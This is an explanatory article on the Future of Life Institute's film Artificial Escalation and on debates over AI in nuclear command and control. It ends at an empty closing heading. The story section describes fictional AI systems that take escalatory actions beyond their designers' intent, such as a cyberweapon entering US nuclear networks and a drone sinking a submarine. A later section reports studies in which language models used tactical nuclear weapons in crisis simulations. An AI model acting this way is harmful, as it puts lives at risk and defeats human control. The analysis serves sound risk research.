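# Artificial Escalation (2023): the Future of Life Institute's short film on AI in nuclear command and control

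## Who made the film, and the background to it

*Artificial Escalation* is a short fictional film about a nuclear war between the United States and China. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, released it on 17 July 2023. The story takes place in 2032, when both countries have built artificial intelligence into the systems they use to control their nuclear weapons. After an incident near Taiwan, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that "everything has sped up", in the words of FLI's web page for the film, and that they have almost no time to stop what follows.

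### Nuclear command and where AI could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack and to order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. In rough outline, the US chain begins with satellites that pick up the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars that find the missile later in its flight. Officers at warning centres, including that of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, assess whether the signal is real and how large the attack is. If the officers think it may be real, senior commanders confer with the president about the attack and the possible responses. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The order goes out as a short coded message to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers, who check that it is authentic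 and carry it out. Other nuclear states divide the work differently, but they too have to warn, assess, advise, order and launch.

All of this may have to happen very fast, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Some states plan for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. The policy lets a state use missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy in their silos. It also leaves a leader only minutes to decide, and it makes a false alarm extremely dangerous because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

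Computers have long been used in nuclear command and control to filter data from satellites and radars, work out where a missile came from and where it will land, and carry messages between headquarters. AI, meaning systems that learn from data, could be added at several further points, and the stakes differ considerably between them. Marion Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, provided people first understand the risks better.

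Further along, AI could help with assessment and advice by merging reports from many sensors, telling commanders what is probably happening and ranking their options. The US military already plans something similar for conventional war. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme would link all the services' sensors in one network and use AI to identify targets and recommend a weapon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'*, which accompanied the film. The same article quotes a much more radical proposal for a US nuclear system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" according to responses fixed in advance.

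In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Such an agreement would do little to change the arrangement in the film, where the AI mostly assesses and advises, and people give the orders.

The usual safeguard for such a system is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before the system carries it out. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that requires people to understand and shape the decision, not just approve a machine's output. The difference matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. In a podcast on AI and nuclear weapons well before the film, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute and her guests discussed automation bias and why a human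 in the loop is "much trickier than it sounds".

The film's plot as a whole is a case of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through steps that nobody meant to have that effect. For example, one side might destroy a radar to protect its aircraft, while the other side relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. The first side intended a limited conventional strike, but the second may take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

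### FLI and its earlier films

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aims to guide powerful new technologies towards doing good and away from causing very large-scale disasters, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. It works through policy advice, public outreach, grants and a programme called Futures, which uses storytelling, scenario planning and forecasting. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the institute and is its president. When the film appeared, FLI was best known for a March 2023 open letter that urged AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 33,000 people signed the letter. FLI was also concerned about nuclear war, and in the month of the film's release it announced its first grants on the subject, for ten projects on its humanitarian effects.

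The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already used fiction in *Slaughterbots* (2017), a film of about eight minutes. It opens with a product launch, where an executive shows off palm-sized drones that find their victims by facial recognition and kill them with a small explosive charge. Unknown parties then turn the drones on politicians and student activists. At the end Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley who released the film with FLI, tells viewers that it only combines and miniaturises technologies that already exist. The film was screened at the UN meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva in the month of its release. MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film 'Slaughterbots'* reports more than 400,000 YouTube views on the initial release. Four years later a trade report put total online views at over 70 million, but gave no breakdown.

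Another objection, which any scenario of this sort has to face, was that the film left out what the other side would do. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued in December 2017 that the US government was already working on ways to defeat small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons. Russell, Tegmark, Conn and Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's executive director, replied in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could still become weapons of mass destruction because they can be scaled up.

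FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, at the end of November 2021. It depicts a future where armies and any group bent on large-scale violence have taken up autonomous weapons. In *Special Newsletter* (2021), Will Jones acknowledges on FLI's behalf that critics had called the first film unrealistic, and answers that autonomous weapons had since appeared on the battlefield. FLI wanted states to adopt the International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The timing of the sequel suited that aim, since *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, places the release just before another round of the UN weapons talks in Geneva.

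*Artificial Escalation* belongs to the same fictional world. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation: The Backstory* gives a timeline of the events behind the film. In it, an arms company named Stratoenergetics has already developed the "slaughterbots", with what FLI calls "negative outcomes". Its chief executive, David Sinclair, persuades a US military committee to buy an AI layer that analyses data and recommends actions to commanders. The product is called TLDR, the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". China separately develops a similar system, TLDR-China. The American customer is a lightly fictionalised version of the Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, which FLI says in its notes is real. Stratoenergetics is fictional, but FLI made a website for it and links to the site from the backstory.

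The drones in the first two films select and kill people without human intervention, so a ban on such weapons would at least address them directly. The same company's new product, TLDR, makes recommendations to officers, who are free to refuse most of them. A treaty against autonomous weapons that target people would therefore not cover it.

### Production

Space Film & VFX, a production and visual effects company in Manchester, produced the film for FLI. In its annual report, FLI describes the work as a partnership and lists it under the Futures programme, whose director was Emilia Javorsky.

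The two organisations had worked together before. Space also made the 2021 sequel to *Slaughterbots*, and its managing director, Matthew Nelson, said in Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* that the team had developed the script, shot in Hungary, Dubai and the UK, and finished the effects in seven weeks. Prolific North also credits the company with the original 2017 film. MediaCityUK credits that film to Space Digital, a Salford firm with the same managing director, which wrote and produced it and supplied 150 visual effects shots.

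Stewart Sugg directed *Slaughterbots* from a script by Matt Wood, but FLI names no director, writer or actors for *Artificial Escalation* on its web page, in its newsletter or in its annual report. FLI also gives no running time for the film.

*Pop up and shoot a 5G enabled virtual production prototype*, an article submitted to the journal *Convergence* in 2025, describes a separate shoot under the same title, directed by Peter Richardson of Royal Holloway, University of London. University researchers filmed a single scene, set in a command bunker, where two analysts who advise the White House on defence watch a nuclear war that an AI has brought about. The bunker was a computer-generated set on large LED screens. One actor stood in a studio in Dundee and the other in Manchester, connected by 5G, and Richardson directed both from Manchester. Space Digital supplied production management and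 crew.

The shoot was meant to test the technology. Abertay University's *5G virtual production breakthrough for UK movie industry* (2023), published nine days after FLI released its film, calls the result a "test sequence" and mentions neither FLI nor the film's title. David Davies, who covered the trial for the broadcasting trade outlet IBC, reports that the shoot took one day and that the connection delay was 80 milliseconds, against a target of under 200. None of these accounts places the footage in the film that FLI released. Richardson's credit is therefore for the test and is not sufficient grounds for listing him as the film's director.

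In 2023 FLI gave its annual Future of Life Award to the makers of two films from 1983: *WarGames*, in which a military computer built to simulate nuclear war comes close to starting one, and *The Day After*, a television drama about the effects of a nuclear attack on American towns. FLI believes both films influenced policymakers and led political leaders to take preventive action. That belief helps explain why FLI, which advises governments, also pays for short films.

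### What FLI published with the film, and why it made it

On the film's web page, FLI sets out the premise, summarises the dangers it sees in bringing AI into NC3, and recommends five papers, including studies from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The page also links to a July 2023 policy primer on the same risks and possible remedies.

The backstory is the most detailed of these documents. It runs from 2023 to 2037 in two parallel columns, one for the United States and Taiwan and one for China. For the day of the war, it gives the time in both places, often to the second. Grey boxes cite research and news reports for individual events, and one note refers readers to expert forecasts of how likely some of the scenario's elements are. FLI describes the film as based on this fuller account, so a detail in the timeline may not appear in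 the film.

The article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and other man-made dangers, came out on the day of the film's release, the eve of a UN Security Council meeting on AI. *Hollywood Talks AI*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter that announced the film to some 29,000 subscribers, shows that Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark wrote the article. All three held senior posts at FLI, so the article presents the film-makers' own case rather than an outside judgement of the film.

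FLI continued to work on the subject after the film. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) set out the institute's recommendations to the US government that November. FLI also funded the February 2025 expert roundtable that led to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), and was a partner in a second roundtable a year later, which led to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

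In an email interview with TIME in September 2023, Tegmark said he wanted the film to show that AI could drive a crisis forward faster than people can assess the situation for themselves, signal their intentions and step back, and that this would greatly increase the risk of nuclear war. Asked why FLI had made it at that moment, he replied that world leaders were considering how AI might threaten international peace and security, and that this was one of the major ways.

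## How the story moves from a stray drone to nuclear war

According to the Future of Life Institute's web page, the AI systems in *Artificial Escalation* were trained mainly on simulations, because there are no real nuclear wars to learn from, and may therefore react erratically to unexpected events. Commanders in a hurry tend to trust the computer. In the newsletter announcing the film, the institute adds that the characters cannot tell what is real from what is fake. People take part in the decisions, but Tegmark described their involvement to TIME as "nominal".

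The exact times, the numbers of weapons and the reasons for most decisions come from the backstory.

### The situation before the crisis

In the Future of Life Institute's backstory, Sinclair closes the sale of TLDR in March 2027. Its developers train it on simulations of the US command network and by supervised learning, comparing its advice with that of a team of human experts and adjusting the system until the two closely agree. TLDR then gives roughly the experts' answer, but much faster. This training should work well for situations that resemble the training cases, but it doesn't ensure good advice in situations the experts never considered. TLDR is in full use by 2030 and gives sound advice in several incidents around Taiwan, so officers have some reason to rely on it.

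Several decisions unrelated to AI also make nuclear war more likely. In early 2031 the United States supplies Taiwan with cruise missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. It says they are conventional but refuses inspections. China gives up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, under which it stored warheads apart from their missiles. It now keeps its nuclear weapons ready to fire at very short notice and has adopted launch on warning. The US military has connected its conventional and nuclear command networks but publicly denies it.

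### From the drone to DEFCON 2

At 2:18 a.m. Mountain Time on 26 October 2032 (4:18 p.m. in China), a Chinese drone malfunctions during an exercise and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR correctly identifies it as an uncrewed aircraft that could carry weapons. Taiwanese commanders choose from TLDR's options and shoot the drone down. Chinese officers have tried to warn the other side that the drone is off course, but the message does not get through in time. They consider the shooting an overreaction.

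The Chinese commanders have also been looking for an excuse to test a new cyberweapon, an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success) to break into networks. China's cyber command has entered the test as a priority in TLDR-China, so the system proposes it even though it would not otherwise be the top option. The commanders launch the weapon at 2:26. It spreads through Taiwan's network into the American one, which the Chinese do not know is connected, and then enters US NC3 by sending a carefully written fax to a machine in Nebraska. The weapon's designers had discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but had not made this impossible.

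At 2:27 the US network detects the intrusion. TLDR urgently requests a higher state of alert, and an operator at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex accepts. A Chinese system that monitors US nuclear forces then raises its own alert level at 2:28:13. Ten seconds later TLDR increases the readiness of American and Taiwanese missile defences, which needs no approval because it counts as only a change of alert level.

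TLDR-China treats the change as a sign of an American first strike. Chinese experts designed it on the assumption that the United States would ready its missile defences at the very start of such an attack, although US planners would do this late, to avoid alarming China. The Chinese system orders missile crews to protect fixed launchers and move mobile ones. By 2:28:37, 24 seconds after the Chinese alert, the same procedure has also begun feeding false data to American information systems, without anyone deliberately choosing this.

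In their *Bulletin* article, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compare this kind of interaction to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", when competing trading algorithms drove share prices down within minutes. The comparison fits these 24 seconds well, but the story's militaries have no safeguard like the automatic five-second trading pause on the Chicago futures exchange that helped stop the crash.

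The false data push TLDR far outside its training. Reports from ships, satellites, radars and social media contradict one another, and TLDR lists the sources as "blinded" and "compromised". Its developers had programmed it to overreact in any step short of killing people because they assumed an operator could always refuse. One of the options it now sends for confirmation is a set of "automatic cyberdefenses", some of which are really attacks. Chinese commanders soon see widespread attacks on their networks from the United States and Taiwan.

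At about 2:32, TLDR recommends DEFCON 2, the second highest of the five US alert levels. Officers accept the recommendation with little resistance, as if it were an order. FLI comments that TLDR should probably have been designed to report that it was far outside its training and to request more data or guidance. The engineering fault is that the system always produces a recommendation and cannot warn users when a recommendation is worth very little.

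### From the submarine to the launches

TLDR-China makes two recommendations, and its operators accept both. The first is a steadily growing cyberoffensive against Taiwan. The second is to move small autonomous underwater drones closer to the American nuclear-armed submarines they secretly follow. The drones carry enough explosive to sink the submarines. US monitors pick up the signal, and after some discussion commanders warn the submarine fleet.

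At 2:42 the USS *Nebraska*, carrying 162 nuclear warheads, detects a nearby drone, A231, approaching. The crew fires a decoy torpedo because a real one exploding at that range could damage the submarine. A231 is programmed not to attack without a specific coded order, but also to avoid capture and to destroy itself if necessary. Steering away from the torpedo takes it towards the submarine, where it blows itself up. The explosion breaches the hull, and by 2:43 the *Nebraska* has sunk with everyone on board. A231 has followed both instructions, but its designers had not allowed for self-destruction beside a submarine amounting to an attack on it.

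A231 is not a nuclear weapon, but its target is part of the US nuclear deterrent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) had warned that conventional uses of autonomous systems could have unanticipated effects on first-strike stability, the degree to which each side is free of pressure to strike first.

Chinese commanders do not know that the submarine has sunk, because the drones report only from time to time. In Washington, the National Security Council debates how to respond, and the president approves a cyberattack, using new AI tools, on China's newer land-based missiles. US officials consider this a measured reply because it targets weapons rather than people. The attack disables 176 warheads, almost a third of China's land-based force, and leaves 376 others deployed on land. Chinese leaders, who have not heard about the *Nebraska*, see it as an unprovoked attempt to disarm them.

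Between 3:00 and 3:30 the fighting around Taiwan grows. Taiwan shoots down more drones, and Chinese aircraft fire on coastal air defences. (The backstory gives 9:25 a.m. for the Chinese attack, which matches neither of its two clocks and is presumably a slip.) Following a prewar plan, Taiwan then fires 34 conventionally armed cruise missiles at military sites on the mainland. They will take 30 to 90 minutes to arrive. At about 3:32 China detects some of them, believes they may be nuclear, and connects them with the sabotage of its own missiles. It concludes that the United States is trying to kill China's leaders and destroy much of its arsenal.

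At 3:51, 93 minutes after the drone strayed, China begins to launch its remaining 376 land-based warheads. US systems report the launches a minute later. By 3:55 the United States is firing 354 warheads from submarines and 345 from silos, before any Chinese missile could have landed. FLI gives TLDR no part in these decisions and does not describe how the two countries' leaders reach them.

### Who decided, and which links need AI

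| Time (a.m.) | Event | Who decided | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:18 | Taiwan shoots down the drone | People, from TLDR's options | No |
| 2:26 | China launches the cyberweapon | People, on advice they had themselves weighted | No |
| 2:26–2:27 | The weapon enters US NC3 | Machine alone | Largely |
| 2:27 | NORAD raises its alert | A person accepted TLDR's advice | No |
| 2:28 | Each side's alerts set off the other's | Machines alone | Yes, at this speed |
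| About 2:32 | The US goes to DEFCON 2 | People accepted TLDR's advice | No |
| By 2:41 | China moves its underwater drones closer | People accepted TLDR-China's advice | Yes, for the drones |
| 2:43 | A231 sinks the *Nebraska* | Machine alone, after the crew fired a decoy | Yes |
| 2:50–3:15 | The US disables 176 warheads | People | It helps |
| About 3:30 | Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles | People | No |
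| 3:51 | China launches 376 warheads | People | No |
| 3:55 | The US launches 699 warheads | People | No |

Machines act alone mostly in the first ten minutes, and people accept a machine's advice mostly in the first 25. After the *Nebraska* sinks, people make every decision, including all those about firing missiles, but they rely on a false picture of events that the machines did much to create. The president and the National Security Council debate at some length and choose a course that TLDR did not suggest, so the later part of the story is not really about officers deferring to a computer.

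Something similar has happened on a small scale in real life. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after an AI-generated intelligence report wrongly linked its cargo to a nuclear weapons programme.

Many of the entries that need no AI have a long history. US commanders put nuclear bombers on DEFCON 2 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads have worried strategists for decades. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, treats AI as speeding up an existing trend in war towards speed, precision and complexity, and so reducing human control. The paradox in the title is that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make small conflicts more likely, because each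 side assumes that fear of nuclear war will keep the other from escalating. Johnson argues that this limit is an illusion and that even low-level aggression between nuclear powers carries a risk of escalation that nobody can remove.

The backstory fits this argument. Taiwan destroys a cheap, uncrewed aircraft, and China replies with what it intends as a very limited test. Both sides expect the incident to remain small. Johnson also notes that leaders in a crisis tend to see their own moves as benign and similar moves by the other side as hostile, which matches the American sabotage and China's reading of it. All of this could happen without AI. AI adds the speed of the early alerts, two accidents that no commander ordered (the intrusion into US NC3 and the loss of the *Nebraska*), and a great deal of false information.

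A rule that kept AI out of NC3, which is FLI's main concern, would remove TLDR's role in the nuclear alerts. It would not affect the cyberweapon, A231 or the American sabotage tools, because they are not part of either country's NC3.

### Which single change would have stopped it

Some software changes would have stopped the escalation early. If the cyberweapon's designers had barred it from nuclear networks, the first US alert would not have happened. Requiring the underwater drones to keep a minimum distance from their targets would have saved the *Nebraska*. But each of these changes prevents one particular accident, which the designers would have had to foresee. Requiring a person to approve every change of alert level would have slowed the exchange at 2:28, but perhaps not stopped it, since the operators in the story accept every recommendation whose outcome FLI describes.

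TLDR could also have helped. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that autonomous systems, used properly, could reduce the risk of accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. A version of TLDR that warned its users at 2:32 that the data made no sense, and advised them to wait, would have done both.

A working hotline is perhaps the most obvious remedy, because it could have helped at almost every stage. Chinese officers could have explained the stray drone, and Washington could have told Beijing about the *Nebraska*. Both governments try to make contact, but they hardly trust each other and didn't set up a reliable channel beforehand. FLI doubts that a hotline would have been enough at the end. There was plenty of time during the cruise missiles' flight to explain that they were conventional, but China would probably not have believed it. Inspections in 2031 would have given China a better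 reason to believe it.

Ending launch on warning looks like the change most likely to have prevented this nuclear exchange. If China had continued to store its warheads apart from its missiles, it could not have fired them at 3:51. The cruise missiles would all have landed by about 5 a.m., and the explosions would have shown that they were not nuclear. This change would have worked even if neither side trusted the other and every AI system failed exactly as FLI describes. It would not have ended the fighting over Taiwan, and the United States would still have lost a submarine, so nuclear war could have started later in another way. FLI seems to recognise how much these older policies matter. In asides in the backstory, it calls China's change of nuclear policy unwise and says the United States refused inspections "very unwisely".

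A sequence with so many necessary steps is unlikely to happen exactly this way. If each of ten steps had an even chance of happening, all ten would happen in about one in a thousand crises. Johnson, who also uses fictional Taiwan scenarios, offers them as illustrations, not predictions, and it makes sense to read the backstory the same way. Other sequences could also end in nuclear war, and a danger common to many of them, such as launch on warning, deserves more attention than a detail like the fax machine in Nebraska.

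### The ending and its source

After further strikes by both sides, 1,023 warheads reach their targets in China and the United States. Several hundred million people die in the first week. Smoke from the fires then blocks sunlight worldwide, cooling farming regions by an average of 8°C and cutting food production to a low of 27% of its pre-war level. According to the backstory, nearly 8 billion people starve by late 2037.

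It cites a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Xia, Robock and colleagues, who modelled what soot from burning cities would do to crops, fisheries and livestock. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The larger war involves about 4,400 warheads and sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Both estimates assume that international trade in food stops.

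On its web page, FLI says a nuclear winter could kill "2 in 3 people on Earth", or roughly 5 billion in a world of 8 billion. The backstory's toll is much higher, at nearly 8 billion, which is more than nine in ten of the about 8.6 billion people the United Nations expects in 2032. FLI reaches this toll with less than a quarter of the warheads in the US–Russian scenario.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the backstory's own estimate of the harvest. If food production fell to 27% of its pre-war level and survivors shared it evenly, it could feed about 2.3 billion people on their pre-war diet, and more on rations. Very unequal distribution would raise the number of deaths, and "to starve" might loosely include people who go hungry but survive. The backstory gives neither the size of its warheads nor the amount of soot, so it is impossible to match its war exactly to one of the paper's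 scenarios. But the number of warheads falls between those in the paper's largest Indian–Pakistani war and its US–Russian war, which suggests a toll of between 2 and 5 billion.

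## The argument that human approval is not human control

The officers in *Artificial Escalation* can refuse most of what the AI recommends, but they almost never do. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that accompanied the film, the Future of Life Institute's Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark argue that real officers would behave in much the same way. They think the most realistic way for people to lose control of AI is to give up control willingly "under the illusion that they still have it". Most stories about losing control of AI instead involve a machine that rebels or a person who misuses one.

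If this argument is right, requiring a person to approve every important step is not enough to keep nuclear weapons under human control, because that person might approve everything while deciding very little.

### Five reasons to keep AI out of NC3

The article begins with how opposing AI systems might react to each other. A military can test its own system, but not against the enemy's real one, and either side may deliberately make its system hard to predict. The article's comparison with the 2010 flash crash understates the harm, since most share prices recovered the same day and nobody can undo a nuclear strike. It also overstates the machines' control, because the algorithms made the trades themselves, whereas a nuclear launch would still need a person's order. The flash crash is therefore a good model for nuclear command only if people approve the machine's advice so quickly that they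 hardly slow it down.

The next reason given is the lack of real training data. Developers who simulate a nuclear war do not know exactly what the other side's weapons can do, and any wrong guess becomes part of the training.

Connecting more sensors and computers gives intruders more ways in and lets a fault in one part spread to the rest. Since each side reacts to the other, a country with excellent security remains exposed to its rival's poor security.

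The authors also worry that AI-generated misinformation will make it harder to know what is happening, and that automation will reduce personal contact between opposing governments. The claim about personal contact is the weakest in the article. A government can automate its radar analysis and still keep a hotline open, and the authors give no example of a country that lost a hotline through automation.

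Their last reason is deference to machines, and the conclusion about human control depends on it. To reject a recommendation sensibly, an officer needs some independent knowledge of the situation and some idea of how the system reached its answer. In a fast crisis with poor communications, the officer may have neither. They think it unrealistic to expect an officer under stress to understand the system when even the designers of modern AI do not fully understand how it works. The other four problems make bad advice more likely and harder to recognise.

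In his interview with TIME, Tegmark responded to the suggestion that the military could simply put enough guardrails in place. He said that the US government opposed a treaty that would force its adversaries to adopt them, that guardrails do nothing about cyberattacks or uncertainty over what is true, and that, "as we saw in the film", nominal human involvement does not guarantee meaningful control. His point about adversaries is good, because one country's restraint does not protect it from another's faulty system. But the film is not evidence of how people behave, because FLI decided what its characters would do.

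### A more cautious document from the same month

The article calls AI in NC3 "a terrible idea" and makes no exception for safer uses, although its closing paragraph narrows the objection to "critical functions". *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), the policy primer that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published alongside the film, is more careful. FLI describes it as a review of existing research that does not reflect its policy positions.

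The primer uses a scheme from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that sorts the risks into three layers. Some come from AI itself, such as unpredictability. Others come from any military use of AI, such as faster fighting. The rest are specific to nuclear weapons, such as a state losing confidence that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike for it to retaliate.

It also reports an assessment of different uses of AI in NC3 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. The assessment found that some uses, especially in communications, might make nuclear war less likely on balance, but that the great majority had either uncertain or destabilising effects. Those two results are rather different, since an uncertain effect is a reason to do more research and only a destabilising one is a clear reason for a ban.

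Governments could ban fully autonomous systems and automated retaliation, while strictly regulating AI that gives early warning or advises commanders. They could require more than one source of information before any launch decision. They could also promise never to use nuclear weapons first, take missiles off high alert, and build hotlines that keep working during a cyberattack. Several of these measures have nothing to do with AI, and they fit the film's plot better than the article's flat rejection does.

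The two documents agree on human control. The primer treats it as meaningful only if people are central to deciding whether, when, where and how to use the weapons, and against which targets. It calls such control "absolutely necessary" but not sufficient. It also cites an argument from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that joint promises to keep humans in charge could help even if nobody can verify them. A state that believes its rival has not automated its nuclear forces has less reason to automate its own.

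### How often people defer to machines

There is good evidence that people sometimes defer to machines, but much less about how often nuclear officers would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the report of a roundtable of 30 specialists, refers to a considerable body of research in which people follow a machine's instructions even when they have obvious reasons not to.

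Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the problem in a national-security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that good training could reduce deference. But the participants were members of the public doing a task with no real consequences, so the results are only a rough guide to how officers would behave in a nuclear crisis.

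Messmer gives two cases from real wars. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. More recently, the operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, reportedly did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. Lack of time may explain these errors just as well as excessive trust does. The distinction matters little for nuclear command, because officers there would also have very little time.

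The best-known counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, knew that the system was largely untested, and decided not to report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In a paper for the 2025 roundtable, Aguirre uses the case to argue that overruling a machine is "a hard and a rare thing". Petrov understood the context and the system's limits, which the *Bulletin* article considers necessary for overruling a machine. A system that had worked well for years would have been harder to doubt, and if it had then reported two hundred missiles, Petrov would have had neither of his reasons for doubting it.

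Chatbots may add to the problem because they sound as if they think. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that these systems only produce likely sequences of words, but that people will defer to them more readily if they believe the systems are seeking the truth and weighing their judgements. This is a plausible extension of research on automation bias, though they offer it as an argument, not an experimental result.

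### Language models in crisis games

Other experiments test what AI itself does in a crisis. The most widely reported is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

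In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulates accidents escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

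The 95% figure counts games in which either model used tactical nuclear weapons, so it is higher than the rate for any one model. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Press accounts vary further because Payne also gives 95% for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the signalling figure, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%.

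The game's rules help explain the result. The side that escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead wins. Nuclear fighting also wears down both sides' forces, but players don't lose cities or family. A model that escalates may simply be playing well. Because no people played the same game, the effect of the rules can't be separated from that of the models.

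In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider (who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution) and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on overall strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling a model that the players it was simulating were pacifists, or "aggressive sociopaths", did not significantly change what it did. Schneider also worked with Juan-Pablo Rivera and others on a 2024 study in which models controlled eight fictional nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

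A model that plays a leader is different from a model that advises one, because in these games nobody could reject the model's choice or ask for other options. To learn how leaders respond to a model's advice, researchers would have to put officers through a simulated crisis, let some of them consult a model, and count how often they followed it when it was wrong. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

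The finding most relevant to such advice is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model like this could give restrained advice for years, as TLDR does in the backstory, and then give very different advice when time was short. The officers would trust it because of a record that no longer applied.

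### Whether leaders would listen

Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, thinks the usual fears about AI and nuclear weapons are misplaced. In a June 2026 commentary for AI Frontiers, he argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice blindly. He says they would not even let AI choose a Supreme Court justice. In a democracy, merely proposing to give AI such a decision could end a career. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and an authoritarian leader is even less likely to share that power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

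This is persuasive about presidents but much less so about the officers below them. In the backstory, the clearest cases of deference are officers approving changes of alert level that a machine suggested. A president who distrusts AI may still rely on a report that AI has filtered and summarised, without knowing which parts came from a machine. Self-confidence is also not the only motive. Erskine and Miller point out that leaders who see AI as a responsible agent can use it to excuse themselves from moral responsibility.

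Singer and FLI also draw opposite conclusions from the lack of real data on nuclear war. FLI thinks it makes AI in NC3 dangerous, whereas Singer counts it among the reasons no government will trust AI with a nuclear decision. Singer's conclusion holds only if governments recognise the weakness and resist pressure to buy the system anyway.

Singer sees three more serious dangers. The first is an arms race in which each side fears falling behind permanently. The second is miscalculation, through deception, faulty analysis, or AI systems that interact with an opponent's for the first time in a real crisis. The third is that AI helps guide hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

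The film shares much of this. Its two powers acquire rival AI systems, the systems first interact in a real crisis, and human leaders then order the launches based on false information. The main difference is missile speed, since the missiles that alarm China in the film's backstory are slow cruise missiles. Singer and FLI disagree mainly about policy. Singer would rather restrict hypersonic weapons than pursue "purely symbolic measures" on AI, while FLI wants hard limits on AI in NC3, though governments could do both.

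### Whether AI could give people more control

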